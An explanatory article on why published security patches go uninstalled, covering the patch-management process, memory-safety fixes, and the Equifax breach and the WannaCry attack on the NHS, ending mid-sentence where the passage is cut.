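# Available software patches and memory-safety fixes left unapplied

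## How a security fix reaches the machines that need it

Some software mistakes let an outsider read a computer's files, take over the machine or stop it working. When a program's developers learn of such a mistake, they usually publish a fix. Someone then has to install it on every machine running the old version. This can take from a day to several years, and some machines never get it, so attackers keep breaking in through flaws for which a fix is already publicly available. AI has the same problem, since a change that makes a model safer protects nobody until it is running in the systems people use.

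### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make it do something its owner does not permit. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability, typically a short program. A *patch* is a change to released software that removes a particular vulnerability. The *vendor* is the company or volunteer project that writes the software and issues its patches, and the *operator* is the organisation that runs the software and is responsible for installing them. Microsoft is the vendor of Windows, and a bank with ten thousand Windows computers is an operator. Many organisations are both, because a company that builds a product on another project's free code must add that project's patches to its product and pass them on to its customers.

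A CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lets security staff confirm that two notices concern the same flaw. CVE-2026-5194, for instance, is a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's account of its hunt for flaws in widely used software, it would have let an attacker forge the certificates that a browser uses to recognise a genuine bank. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised bodies, often the vendors themselves, assign the numbers. When deciding whether they have one vulnerability or two, they should consider whether someone could fix each independently, so a CVE number corresponds roughly to one repair.

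A severity score rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow. The US standards institute NIST keeps a public database of CVEs, and its staff used to try to score and annotate every entry. They stopped trying in April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the staff could not clear the backlog even though they annotated nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. They now annotate only priority entries, and an operator who wants an independent score for a vulnerability in an obscure product may have to ask for one.

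The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) list, which covers flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of use by attackers, and a clear remedy. An attack on a decoy machine counts as use, but scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or publishing a demonstration exploit does not. Because of the third condition, operators can act on every flaw on the list, even if all they can do is disconnect the product.

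### Seven steps from release to confirmation

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for NIST, is the standard American description of the process. Its stages can be split into seven steps, divided roughly where the work passes from one group to another. The example used here is a city council with 2,000 machines, some of which run a program whose vendor has just released a patch.

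1. The notice reaches the right person. The vendor publishes an advisory, and somebody on the council's security staff has to see it, which in practice means subscribing to the vendor's announcements or to a vulnerability feed. This can fail for very dull reasons, such as a mailing list that still points to an employee who left in the spring.

2. Someone finds the affected systems. The security staff and the administrators who run the machines look the program up in the *asset inventory*, the council's record of its machines and software. The record has to go down to the level of individual libraries, because the flawed code is often a component inside some other product with a different name. Souppaya and Scarfone doubt that a complete inventory is even possible and recommend automated tools that update a nearly complete one constantly. They reject the older habit of a monthly or quarterly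 scan. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, failed at this step in 2017.

3. Someone decides to act. The decision tends to belong to two people at once, whoever answers for security and whoever answers for the service, say the head of the tax office, who will lose her system for an evening. They can patch, reduce the risk some other way, live with it, shift part of it to an insurer or a hosting company, or get rid of the software. Souppaya and Scarfone describe a bias towards waiting: managers see an outage from a patch as harm they did to themselves, and an outage from an attack as harm a third party did to them. The authors think this misleading, since the council can largely control the first kind of outage and not the second.

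4. Administrators test the patch. They confirm that it really comes from the vendor and that nobody has tampered with it, then try it on a few machines and watch for a *regression*, something that worked before the update and fails after it. A routine trial may last days with technical staff and then weeks with a larger group of volunteers. In an emergency it shrinks to hours or minutes. Testing can still miss problems.

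5. Administrators install it, or a tool does so on their instructions. On some products the vendor pushes the patch out directly, and on others an employee has to agree to it. Certain regulated equipment only the manufacturer may touch, and a council that went ahead alone could void its warranty. If the administrators skipped earlier patches on which the new one depends, those have to go on first.

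6. Someone restarts or rebuilds the system. A running program generally goes on using the code it loaded when it started, so the corrected file can sit on the disk while the flawed version carries on in memory. Firefox, for example, downloads its fixes in the background but needs the user to restart the browser. Where a developer has built a flawed library into a larger application, that developer has to rebuild the application with the corrected library and put it back into service.

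7. Someone checks the result. The security staff confirm that the patch is present and has taken effect, and they keep checking, because a user may remove it or an administrator may restore an old copy of the machine from a backup. *Remediation* means the removal of a vulnerability together with this confirmation. A patch also does nothing about an intruder who arrived before it. In a directive of June 2026, CISA (2026) therefore ordered federal agencies, in designated scenarios, to look for signs of a break-in that preceded the patch.

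None of these steps is difficult taken singly. The trouble is that a machine has to get through all of them. Suppose that each step succeeds for 95% of systems, and that success at one has no bearing on success at another. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general: the share of systems that come through is 0.95 to the seventh power, which is 0.698, or about 70%. At the council some 600 of the 2,000 machines would drop out somewhere along the way if all of them needed the patch, though nobody on the staff did worse than 95%. (A machine that misses only the final check is in fact fixed. Nobody knows it.)

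Perfecting a single step raises the total only to 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. To fix and confirm 95% of systems, every step would have to succeed about 99.3% of the time.

The weak part of this estimate is its assumption that failures at each step are independent. In practice they cluster, since an old server that is missing from the inventory is probably also hard to test and restart. If the same machines failed at every step, 95% would get the fix, and if no machine failed at more than one step, 65% would. Some failures also affect a whole organisation. If nobody at the council reads an advisory, all of its affected machines stay unpatched, so an average of 70% across many operators could include some that patched none.

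### Attackers read patches too

Before a vendor releases a patch, the vendor and the person who found the flaw may be the only ones who know about it. Afterwards, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. If the new version checks the length of a message before storing it, the old one presumably did not. A vague advisory does not prevent this comparison, because the vendor still has to ship the corrected code. The technique is called *patch diffing*, and it works on compiled programs as well as source code, though compiled programs take more work.

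A machine still running the old version is usually in more danger the day after a fix is released than the day before. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call this period of exposure the patch gap. The danger can be greater with open-source software, because the fix often appears in the project's public code before it is released to users.

The industry customarily assumes that operators have some time to install a patch. Researchers who find a flaw conventionally withhold the details until about 45 days after the patch. Patch diffing long gave operators a similar margin, because few people could do it and it took them weeks. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Xiao and colleagues report that current language models do much of the work of patch diffing in hours. They work for Anthropic, which makes the models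 they tested and has an interest in showing them to be powerful, but CISA also says, more cautiously, that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw.

Withholding patches would not solve this, because an attacker may find the flaw independently, and even operators who would have installed the fix within a day would be left unprotected.

### Removing one flaw or a whole class of them

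All of this has to happen again for the next vulnerability, but one large family of flaws has a remedy that deals with many of them at a time.

A *memory-safety flaw* is a vulnerability in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The textbook case is the buffer overflow. For example, a program might reserve 16 bytes of memory (a buffer) for a user's name. The next byte happens to record whether the user is an administrator, with 0 for no and anything else for yes. If the program copies in the name without checking its length, a user can enter 17 characters. The first 16 fill the buffer, and the last overwrites the next byte. That byte is no longer 0, so the program treats the user as an administrator.

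A patch for this flaw might be a single line that rejects names longer than 16 bytes. It would work, but it would leave the same oversight in the code that handles addresses, passwords or file names. Someone has to find each of those flaws, and each needs its own patch, which must go through the same seven steps.

The other remedy is to write the program in a *memory-safe language*, one whose compiler or runtime prevents most such errors by default. The programmer can still forget to check the length, but the language keeps the 17th byte from being written where it shouldn't be, and it does the same for all other code written in it. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to one such language, Rust, arguing that producing fewer flaws has a more lasting effect than patching them faster.

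Some hardware changes can block attacks without removing the underlying flaw. A hardware shadow stack, for example, is a second, protected copy of the return addresses a program uses to find its way back after finishing a subtask. If an attacker overwrites the ordinary copy, the processor detects the mismatch and stops the program. This blocks one common way of exploiting the flaw, but it would not help with the 17-character name, because that attack never changes a return address.

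Memory-safe languages and new processor features each prevent only some vulnerabilities. A program written in a memory-safe language can still fail to ask for a password, for example. Both remedies also have to reach the operator's machines, the rewritten program as an update and the processor feature through the purchase of a new processor. However, one such delivery can replace many separate security updates.

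### No fix, a fix not installed, and a fix only believed installed

A machine can have a known vulnerability for three different reasons, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Sometimes no fix exists. This has become more common lately because AI systems find flaws faster than people can repair them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. The number patched is low partly because many of the reports were recent and some repairs probably went uncounted. Still, several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In other cases, the vendor has stopped supporting the product and will never issue a patch. The operator can then switch off the vulnerable feature, isolate the machine from the network or replace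 it.

Sometimes a fix exists but the operator has not installed it. This can be neglect, but delay can also be defensible for a while, such as when a hospital device needs new safety certification after any change, or when the law requires approved encryption software and the corrected version is not yet approved. In either case, somebody knows, or could easily find out, that the fix is missing.

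The third possibility is that the operator wrongly believes the fix is in place. An administrator may have installed it but never restarted the server, a technician may have reset a device to its factory settings and brought back the old software, or the patch itself may have been defective and failed to remove the flaw. Checks can also miss the problem. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that scans tend to report too few vulnerabilities when they do not log in to the machines they examine.

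Errors in the inventory have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose the council's inventory lists 1,800 of its 2,000 machines, all 2,000 run the vulnerable program, and staff patch 98% of the listed machines. The monthly report to management will show 98% patched and 36 machines left to do, but the true figures are 88% (1,764 of 2,000) and 236.

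## Finding every system that needs the patch: the Equifax breach

Equifax, like the council in the last example, lacked a complete inventory. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion are the three large American credit-reporting companies, which collect records of what people borrow and repay and sell reports and scores to lenders. In 2017 intruders entered Equifax's network through a flaw whose patch had been out for two months, and copied names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and other personal data. The House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), written by the committee's Republican majority staff, puts the number of people affected at 148 million, or 56% of American adults.

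The breach is unusually well documented. *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the House committee's summary of its findings, describes a 14-month investigation that covered more than 122,000 pages of documents and transcribed interviews with three former employees. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* draws on separate interviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, produced a third account, *Data Protection* (2018). GAO worked largely from documents and statements from Equifax and its security consultant and did not independently check the company's controls, so a fair amount of the public record is Equifax's own description of what went wrong.

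### What the flaw allowed

Apache Struts is a free toolkit for building web applications in Java. Developers copy its library files into their own application, and the library handles tasks such as reading the requests that browsers send. Equifax used Struts in its online dispute portal, where people could upload documents to contest mistakes in their credit reports.

The flaw, CVE-2017-5638, was in the code that handles uploads. A browser sending a file also sends a short label that gives the type of content. When the label made no sense, Struts tried to include it in an error message, and in doing so it treated the text of the label as an instruction to evaluate. A stranger could therefore put commands where the label belonged, and the server would run them with whatever permissions the application had. The attacker did not need a password. NIST gave the flaw the highest possible severity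 score. (Java is a memory-safe language, which made no difference, because this was not a memory error.)

Each application included its own copy of Struts, so patching the portal meant rebuilding it. Somebody first had to know that the portal used Struts, which its public pages did not show.

### Sixty-seven days

The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Struts, released the patch on 7 March 2017. The next day US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, issued an alert that reached Equifax's security staff. On 9 March they emailed a notice to more than 400 employees, reminding them that company policy allowed 48 hours to patch a critical vulnerability.

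The first intruders arrived within that time. Equifax told GAO that on 10 March unidentified people scanned its systems for the flaw, found it on the server behind the dispute portal, and used a ready-made exploit to confirm that they could run commands there. They took no data. On 13 May, in what GAO describes as a separate incident, attackers entered the portal and began looking for personal information. Equifax noticed them on 29 July. In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft.

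An Equifax that followed its own rule to the letter would have patched the portal by 11 March, perhaps a day too late to keep out the first visitors. The theft, however, began 63 days after that deadline and 67 days after the patch came out. If the two incidents really were separate, a company that spent seven weeks testing and rebuilding the portal would still have finished before the thieves came. (The patch alone would not have been enough if the March intruders had left a hidden way in and passed it on.)

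Equifax had a short patching deadline and its security staff announced it promptly, so it is a poor example of a company that patched too slowly. Nobody patched the portal by the deadline because the notice never reached the people who would have done the work, and the company's searches did not find the vulnerable software.

### The notice and the missing list

The Senate subcommittee found that the developer who knew Equifax used Struts in the portal was not on the mailing list for the notice. His manager was on the list but did not forward the message to him or anyone else on the team. Equifax officials gave GAO a less specific account, saying that the list was out of date and that the notice did not reach the people responsible for installing the patch.

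In October 2017 Equifax dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior vice-president in its technology department, for failing to forward the patch notice. Payne told House investigators that it made no sense to expect someone at his level to pass every such alert down to people several layers below him, which was a reasonable objection.

A security team sends many alerts. If a process works only when each of 400 recipients considers who else might need a given alert, it will fail fairly often, even if the recipients are conscientious.

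The security staff had to email everybody because they had no complete asset inventory. With one, they could have searched for every application containing an affected version of Struts and found the person responsible for each system. They could then have written to those people individually and followed up with anyone who did not answer. As it was, when a recipient did not reply, the staff could not tell whether that person had patched their systems, had none to patch, or had not opened the message.

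Equifax staff discussed the Struts flaw at their monthly meetings on current threats in March and April, but not at later ones. According to the Senate subcommittee, senior managers did not routinely attend these meetings, and follow-up was limited.

### Two scans that found nothing

Equifax also searched for the vulnerable software directly, which ought to have made up for a badly addressed email. It did so twice.

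Equifax first searched for affected systems on 9 March, the day of the internal notice. It ran a component scan, which checks a machine's files for known open-source software, and found no affected copy of Struts. According to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, an account of the House findings, the committee heard that Equifax had run the scan on the root directory but not on the subdirectory where Struts was listed. The root directory is the top level of a computer's filing system, and all other folders sit beneath it.

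About a week after the alert, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw and again missed the portal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that later sued the company, attributed the miss to a scanner that was not configured to search all the potentially vulnerable systems. The tools searched only some of the company's systems, but staff treated the results as if they covered all of them.

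Equifax's staff needed some idea of how often the scanner missed vulnerable copies of Struts before they could learn much from a clean scan. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that before scanning they thought it 80% likely that the company had a vulnerable copy, and that the scanner would find such a copy 60% of the time. Out of 100 companies in that position, 80 would have the flaw, and the scanner would miss it in 32 of them. The other 20 would correctly get clean results, so 32 of the 52 clean results, or about 62%, would be wrong. If the scanner caught 99% of vulnerable copies, only about 4% of clean results would be wrong. Nobody knows what the true numbers were at Equifax. A second scan helps only if it can find copies that the first one misses.

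An easy way to test a scanner is to run it on a machine that certainly has the flaw and see whether it raises an alarm. Equifax may well have had suitable machines. Its officials told GAO that they overlooked the portal while the company was installing the Struts patch elsewhere. If that account is right, someone knew of other systems that ran Struts, and Equifax had reason to recheck a component scan that found no affected copy anywhere.

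An inventory used alongside the scan would also have helped, because Equifax had nothing to compare the scan results with. If the inventory lists Struts on the dispute portal and the scanner finds nothing there, either someone has already patched it or the scanner is not working, and a phone call to the developer can establish which.

### The warning of 2015

Equifax's auditors had described most of this two years earlier. In 2015 they reviewed the company's patching and found more than 8,500 vulnerabilities with overdue patches, over 1,000 on systems that outsiders could reach and over 7,500 on internal ones. According to the Senate subcommittee, they also reported that Equifax missed the deadlines in its own patching policy and had no comprehensive inventory of its technology. Patching ran on what the auditors called an "honor system," in which the security team told administrators what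 to install and nobody checked that they had done so.

The backlog is large, but its size is hard to interpret without more context. A large company always has some overdue patches, and the count depends on whether one flaw on a hundred servers is recorded as one item or a hundred. The finding about the honor system is more damaging because it describes how the March 2017 failure would happen. The security team would issue an instruction with a deadline, and nobody would find out whether anyone had carried it out.

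Equifax did not audit its patching again before the breach, and it left several of the 2015 findings unresolved. A follow-up audit might not have found the portal, but it would have required someone to state whether the inventory existed yet. In early 2017, Equifax still did not have one.

Outsiders had little power to make Equifax inventory its systems. US financial-privacy rules already required the company to maintain a comprehensive security programme, but GAO explains that the FTC, which enforced that requirement, had no authority to send in examiners and generally had to wait for an incident before acting. The federal consumer-finance bureau did have examiners at the larger credit-reporting companies, but it had no authority over the security rule, and its recent examinations had concentrated on the accuracy of credit reports and the handling of disputes. The investment-research firm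 MSCI was sceptical of Equifax's security. In assessments quoted by IT World Canada, it saw no evidence of data-breach plans or regular audits of security policy, and in April 2017 it left the company's rating unchanged. Its assessment might have led investors to sell their shares, but MSCI had no authority over Equifax.

### The executives' defence

Several of the people in charge thought Equifax had behaved reasonably. The head of the team that tracked threats and vulnerabilities told the Senate subcommittee that the response to the Struts flaw was defensible and justifiable. The chief information officer, whose department was responsible for installing patches, said that patching was a job "six levels down" from him and that nobody had told him about the flaw. He said he did not understand why the company had missed it and did not think Equifax could have done anything differently.

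Richard Smith, chief executive during the breach, gave Congress a simpler explanation in October 2017. One person had failed to pass on the instruction to patch, and then a scanner had failed to find the flaw. On this account, Equifax had a sound process with a backup, and both failed at once through bad luck.

Parts of this defence are sound. The security team passed on the alert within a day, set a strict deadline and looked for the flaw in two different ways, which is more than many companies would have done. A chief information officer at a company of that size cannot follow every patch. The alert's importance is also easier to see after the theft than it was for staff at the time, who saw it as one of many.

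The mailing list left out the developer and the scanner left out the portal for much the same reason: Equifax had no reliable record of what it ran and who looked after it. The scan was therefore a weaker backup than it appeared to be. The chief information officer's remark also counts against him, because a manager six levels above a task needs a report on whether it is being done, and the 2015 auditors had said there was no such check.

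Equifax also divided responsibility in a way that made the gap easy to miss. The security team learned about vulnerabilities and the technology department fixed them, but the two had different bosses, with the chief security officer reporting to the company's top lawyer. Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018) highlights the House finding that Equifax lacked clear "lines of authority" over digital security. Each department could truthfully say it had done its part, because the security team had sent the notice and the administrators who never received it had not ignored any instruction.

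### How one server led to 51 databases

The missing patch let the attackers into a web portal, but other weaknesses let them reach the records of half the country's adults. The portal used three databases. From there the attackers found files containing unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to reach 48 more databases unrelated to credit disputes. Equifax had not *segmented* its network, meaning it had not put barriers between systems with no reason to communicate. The attackers ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal business required, and the databases had no limit that would have stopped them. They took the data out in small pieces over encrypted connections, so that it looked like ordinary web traffic.

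Equifax had bought a device to inspect network traffic for signs of an attack, but the digital certificate it needed to read encrypted traffic had expired. The device continued to let encrypted traffic through without inspecting it. When an administrator installed a new certificate on 29 July, staff saw suspicious commands almost immediately. They blocked the addresses involved, but saw more suspicious activity the next day and took the portal offline.

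The expired certificate was a smaller failure of the same kind as the missed patch. Nobody made a small, routine update that was due by a known date, and the company went on believing it had a protection that was no longer working. Here too, a list would have exposed the problem, in this case one showing when each certificate expired. House investigators found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 on equipment that monitored business-critical sites.

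The official accounts disagree on how long this certificate had been expired. The Senate subcommittee says eight months, since November 2016. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach, which points to the summer of 2016, and the House Oversight Committee says 19 months, which points to around the start of that year. Different end dates cannot explain a gap that large. Equifax had many expired certificates, so the investigators may have been looking at different ones, though that is a guess. In all three accounts, the device could not inspect traffic at any point during the theft, so the disagreement affects how negligent Equifax looks but not the explanation of how the attackers escaped notice.

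GAO and the House committee say the attack lasted 76 days, while the Senate subcommittee says 78. The difference probably comes from how they counted, since 13 May to 29 July is 78 days if both the first and last days are included and 76 if neither is.

Any of these other protections could have reduced the harm considerably. If Equifax had put barriers between its databases, the attackers might have taken only the dispute records, and a working certificate might have let staff spot them in May. The patch was still important, but the figure of 148 million reflects the failure of several defences together, so it would be wrong to attribute it to one missed update.

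### What TransUnion and Experian did

TransUnion and Experian, Equifax's two main competitors, held the same kind of data and received the same warning about Struts in March 2017, but neither reported a breach through the flaw. The Senate subcommittee compared the three companies and found that both competitors kept an inventory of their technology, scanned more often than Equifax, and used software to verify that patches were in place. TransUnion began patching its vulnerable copies of Struts within days. Experian found a vulnerable server and took it offline to patch it.

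This comparison is better than most in the field because the companies were in the same business under the same regulators, faced the same flaw in the same week, and had good reason to expect attacks. It also counts against the chief information officer's claim that nothing could have gone differently, since two companies in the same position acted differently. A large credit-reporting company could evidently keep a usable inventory in 2017, even if a complete one may be unattainable, as Souppaya and Scarfone suspect.

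Three companies, though, provide little evidence of how much an inventory helps. Even if inventories made no difference and attackers chose one of the three at random, the company without a proper inventory would be the victim one time in three. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the inventory from the effects of scanning and verification, because TransUnion and Experian had all three. Good management in general could also explain the difference, since it would produce both better inventories and better security. The investigators also knew which company had been breached before they began looking for differences.

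Luck probably played some part too, since attackers might have breached a vulnerable server at Experian, as they did at Equifax, if they had reached it first. An inventory also doesn't keep out every attacker. In 2015 Experian disclosed that intruders had taken data on about 15 million people who had applied for service with T-Mobile.

The stronger evidence that inventories matter comes from inside Equifax. Investigators traced the notice from inbox to inbox, found where it stopped, and identified the folder that the first scan had not searched. At each point, a record of what software the portal ran and who maintained it would have given someone a reason to look again. This evidence shows how the failure happened at Equifax, but not how often other companies fail in the same way.

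### The settlement

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle claims by the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most states. Of the guaranteed amount, $300 million went to a fund for the people affected, $175 million to the states and $100 million to the bureau as a penalty. Equifax agreed to add up to $125 million to the fund if the initial $300 million ran out. The guaranteed total comes to a little under $4 for each of the roughly 147 million people affected, by the FTC's count.

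In its complaint, the FTC focused on Equifax's lack of follow-up, saying that the company's security team had ordered the patch within 48 hours but had not made sure that the responsible employees applied it. The settlement required Equifax to set deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities based on their severity and how easily attackers could exploit them, and to confirm that staff had received and completed any instruction to patch. Equifax also had to document a comprehensive inventory of its hardware and software, including the location of each item.

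Equifax's auditors had pointed out much the same gaps in 2015. This time, the board had to certify every year that the company was complying, and an outside assessor had to examine the security programme every two years for two decades.

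## Getting a patch installed across many organisations: WannaCry and the NHS

Equifax was a single company, so its managers could order staff to install a patch. It was far less clear who could give such an order in the English National Health Service (NHS). In 2017 the service consisted of 236 trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and community services, and about 7,500 GP practices, the local surgeries most patients visit first. Each was responsible for the security of its own computers. On 12 May 2017 malware called WannaCry spread through many of them, using a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier.

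### From patch to worm

Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017 in security bulletin MS17-010. The patch fixed a memory-safety flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. Anyone who could open a file-sharing connection to an unpatched computer could run programs on it without a password.

The US National Security Agency had known about the flaw for some time and had written an exploit for it, EternalBlue. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online, so attackers no longer had to work out the flaw from the patch. The patch had been available for a month by then, and another four weeks passed before somebody turned the exploit into WannaCry.

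WannaCry was *ransomware*, which encrypts a computer's files to make them unreadable and then demands payment for the key. It was also a *worm*, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. Each copy tried one network address after another to find computers that accepted file-sharing connections. When it found one without the patch, it used the exploit to start a new copy there, which began searching too. If every copy infected one new computer every ten minutes (an invented rate), a single infected computer would become 1,024 in an hour and forty minutes.

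*Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), the official review by the chief information officer for health and social care in England, concluded that WannaCry more likely got in through a file-sharing connection left open to the internet than by email, the route many people had first assumed. It then spread between NHS sites partly over N3, a private broadband network that linked all of them.

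The worm reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. Its *Investigation* (2018) is the main public account of the English case. Renault and Nissan halted production at some plants, and the Russian interior ministry, FedEx and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica reported infections.

WannaCry stopped spreading that Friday evening because of a check in its own code. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and it shut down if it got a reply. A British security researcher registered the address and put a server there, so new copies got a reply and stopped. This *kill switch* did not decrypt any files or repair any computers. Unpatched machines were still just as vulnerable, and anyone could have released a version of the worm without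 the check.

### The damage in England

WannaCry infected 34 trusts and locked their staff out of computers and equipment. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without reporting an infection, mostly because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution or because they shared data with a trust that had. The worm also infected 595 GP practices, about 8% of the total, and eight other organisations. (Many accounts give 81 trusts, 37 of them infected. Those are the auditors' figures from October 2017, which they corrected the following April.)

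Staff at the infected trusts could not open patient records or send out test results, and many went back to pen and paper. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total, and trusts disconnected others to protect them. Five hospitals diverted ambulances. NHS England, which co-ordinated the response, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and identified at least 139 patients who had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled. It estimated the total number of cancellations at 19,494 by adding the follow-up appointments that normally go with first appointments. Nobody counted cancelled GP appointments. Trusts reported no harm to patients, and officials said that no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

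Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England. NHS England believes this was because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the researcher activated the kill switch. If so, some trusts elsewhere had the same unpatched computers and avoided infection only because the worm was a few hours later in reaching them, so the fact that a trust was not infected is weak evidence that it had patched well.

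### Windows 7 and Windows XP

Much of the early press coverage was largely wrong to blame Windows XP, a 2001 operating system for which Microsoft had stopped issuing public patches in 2014. The explanation was plausible because XP had the flaw and the NHS was known to have many old machines.

About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still used Windows XP on the day of the attack, down from 18% in 2015. More than 90% used Windows 7, for which Microsoft had issued the patch in March. NHS Digital, the agency that ran the service's national computer systems, told the auditors that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 without the patch.

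Data from outside the health service support the same conclusion. Colon's *Windows 7 Computers Impacted Most By WannaCry, Experts Say* reported that 98% of the infected machines seen by the security company Kaspersky Lab ran some version of Windows 7. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, said in Dark Reading's *WannaCry Hit Windows 7 Machines Most* that the attackers had not switched on support for XP. In Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*, he said he had seen fewer than a dozen infected XP machines, and that most seemed to belong to people testing the worm. Ars Technica pointed out that Kaspersky's figures cover only its own customers. Another firm, BitSight, put the Windows 7 share at 67%. The remaining third were not necessarily XP machines, because other versions of Windows also had the flaw.

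XP did cause some of the trouble in hospitals. Some scanners and blood-testing machines had it built in, and Smart lists such equipment as affected by the attack. This is hard to reconcile with Raiu's remark that there were no real XP infections. Part of the explanation may be that hospitals disconnected XP equipment as a precaution, which also put it out of use.

Trusts with Windows 7 had not installed an available patch, whereas those with XP generally had none to install until Microsoft issued one immediately after the attack. Most of the infected devices would still have been infected if the NHS had removed every XP machine before May 2017.

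### Advice without authority

NHS Digital alerted trusts to the patch in March and again in late April, at least two weeks before the worm struck. The auditors date the alerts 17 March and 28 April. Smart dates them 16 March and 25 April, and adds that the second followed intelligence from BT, the company that ran N3, about a specific threat.

The patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, so the attack was not a zero-day, meaning one that uses a flaw before its vendor has a fix. Rob Shaw, NHS Digital's deputy chief executive, later described it to MPs as a "zero-day attack".

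Smart's review notes that NHS Digital's alerts only advised trusts, because it had no power to instruct them. The Department of Health, which was responsible for the whole system, had no formal way of finding out whether trusts had followed the advice. Equifax's security staff had at least issued an order, though nobody checked whether it was obeyed. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, and NHS Improvement, which oversaw trusts' performance, could require a trust to improve, but neither was mainly concerned with computers.

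NHS Digital also offered trusts voluntary security inspections. It had carried out 88 by 12 May, and no trust had passed. The MPs who questioned officials in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) treated this as damning. By February 2018, NHS Digital had inspected 200 trusts, and all of them had failed. Shaw said that the standard was high and that some trusts had failed only on patching. WannaCry exploited missing patches, which weakens this defence. But because every inspected trust failed, the test could not identify those most in need of help, and NHS Digital could not make a trust act on the result.

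NHS Digital's own review found that trusts with fairly mature security mostly followed the advice, while the vulnerable ones took no action to improve. This is always likely with a voluntary scheme, because an organisation needs competent security staff before it can make much use of an alert.

Sir Chris Wormald, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the less affected trusts seemed to be those whose boards took a wider interest in security. The auditors found no similar pattern in the CQC's leadership ratings. The CQC had rated four of the 34 infected trusts (12%) as inadequately led, against 7% of the others, but one trust fewer would have reduced the 12% to 9%. Its inspectors had also not looked at how trusts managed computer security. Size was a slightly better predictor of infection. Twenty-three of the infected trusts had more staff than the median trust, compared with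 the 17 expected by chance.

A power to compel patching might have made a considerable difference to ordinary office computers. On the afternoon of the attack, NHS England began requiring trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch. By Sunday evening, 3,486 GP practices, a little under half, had installed it. They had help from IT suppliers working through the weekend, and no one doubted the threat. Even so, many of them installed within two days a patch they had left uninstalled for two months.

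### Why hospitals did not simply update

Patching is harder for hospitals than for GP practices. Smart, who used to run the computer systems at the Royal Free, a London trust with more than 10,000 PCs and other devices, told the Public Accounts Committee that a hospital has to weigh the technical risk of not installing a patch against the clinical risk of installing it, because a regression could affect software doctors are using to treat someone. Installing the patch may also put a system out of use for a while. Some trusts had also inherited several versions of Windows through mergers.

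Suppliers generally maintained the software inside equipment such as scanners, and the hospital could not update it. NHS England and NHS Digital told the auditors that support from these suppliers was often poor. Replacing the equipment did not reliably solve the problem. Simon Stevens, the chief executive of NHS England, said that even newly installed machines often came with Windows XP. Shaw said that the big companies that supply patient-record systems patch all their customers together and cannot patch one hospital early.

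Money was also short. Smart's review describes historic underinvestment in network security and up-to-date software. The government had set aside £4.2 billion for national NHS computing programmes between 2015 and 2020, and originally earmarked £50 million of it, or 1.2%, directly for security. Wormald objected that such figures understate the effort put into security, because replacing an old system also makes it safer and trusts spent their own money too. Even so, trusts had to buy new computers from the same budget that paid for wards and operating theatres.

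None of this explains all of the unpatched machines. A firewall, which controls connections between networks, could have blocked file-sharing traffic from outside, and the auditors found that better-managed firewalls would have guarded trusts against infection whether or not they had patched. Hospitals could also have segmented their networks to keep XP scanners apart from other machines. Some had not, and neither had Equifax, so a worm that reached one machine could try to infect every other machine on the network. Isolation has drawbacks, since staff may have to carry results from a disconnected scanner by hand, but it did not require the supplier's permission or a new scanner. Sir Amyas Morse, head of the National Audit Office, said that basic security practice could have prevented what he called a relatively unsophisticated attack.

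### The cost to everyone else

An unpatched computer puts connected computers at risk as well as itself, because a worm can spread from it to them. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a decision an *externality*. In May 2017, trusts without a reported infection lost access to test results held by infected trusts, and other hospitals had to take ambulances that five of the infected trusts turned away. A trust deciding whether to spend a weekend patching would have had little reason to consider the harm to other trusts.

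August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, built a mathematical model of the problem. It has a network of users who each decide for themselves whether to patch. Patching is costly for them, and everyone who leaves it undone adds to the risk for the rest. August and Tunca compared four policies:

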